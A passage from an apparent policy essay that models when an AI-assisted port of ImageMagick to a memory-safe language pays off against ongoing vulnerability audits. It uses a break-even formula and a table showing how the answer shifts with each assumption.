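port and audits: *P* + *T*(*a* + (1 − *s*)*nc* + *U*)

The cost of running the audit appears in both and cancels out. What the port saves is the work on the vulnerabilities it avoids, so it breaks even after

*T* = *P* / (*snc* − *U*) years

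If *U* is larger than *snc*, it never does.

For ImageMagick, suppose that a $20,000 audit finds 50 vulnerabilities a year, that each costs $3,000 to handle, and that a port avoids half of them. The port then saves 0.5 × 50 × $3,000, or $75,000 a year. Assume the port costs $434,000, made up of $154,000 for model use and $280,000 for one engineer-year of supervision and checking. If ImageMagick's own developers switch to the port completely, *U* is zero and the port breaks even after 5.8 years.

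That answer is not robust. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Changed assumption | Yearly saving | Breaks even after |
|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | 5.8 years |
| 253 vulnerabilities a year, as in 2026 | $380,000 | 1.1 years |
| 3 vulnerabilities a year, as in 2024 | $4,500 | 96 years |
| The port avoids 17%, as Stenberg estimates for curl | $25,500 | 17 years |
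| Each vulnerability costs $1,000 to handle | $25,000 | 17 years |
| The port costs $23,000, with no engineer | $75,000 | 4 months |
| An engineer works half-time to follow the C version | None (a loss of $65,000) | Never |
| The number of vulnerabilities falls by a fifth each year | $75,000 at first, then falling | Never |

The $1,000 in the fifth row may be more realistic than IFP's $3,000. Stenberg's workload was more than one report a day, which suggests that each took him at most a day, or about $1,000 of his time. But his colleagues also worked on the reports, and some of the reports were wrong.

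In the last row, the yearly numbers would be 50, 40, 32 and so on, which never add up to more than 250 vulnerabilities, however long the audits continue. Avoiding half of them saves at most $375,000, less than the port costs. The case for a port is strongest if audits keep finding memory errors at a steady rate. Stronger models could sustain that rate for years.

Cheaper models would strengthen the case for porting. They would lower *P* and make larger audits affordable, and larger audits would find more vulnerabilities for people to handle. They would do little to reduce the cost of the engineer-year, which already accounts for most of the $434,000.

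The formula also leaves out attacks, which could matter more than everything it includes. At IFP's average of $4.8 million per incident, a $434,000 port pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one such incident by nine percentage points. But the known attacks on ImageMagick give little reason to assume that a port would do so. Attackers are known to have exploited about 0.3% of its roughly 900 published vulnerabilities, not far from IFP's assumption of 0.5%, but none of the exploited ones was a memory error.

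Those who pay for a port would also rarely be those who avoid the loss. ImageMagick's developers, for example, would bear the cost, while most of the benefit would go to websites that use the program for free. IFP gives a similar reason for asking the government to fund such work.
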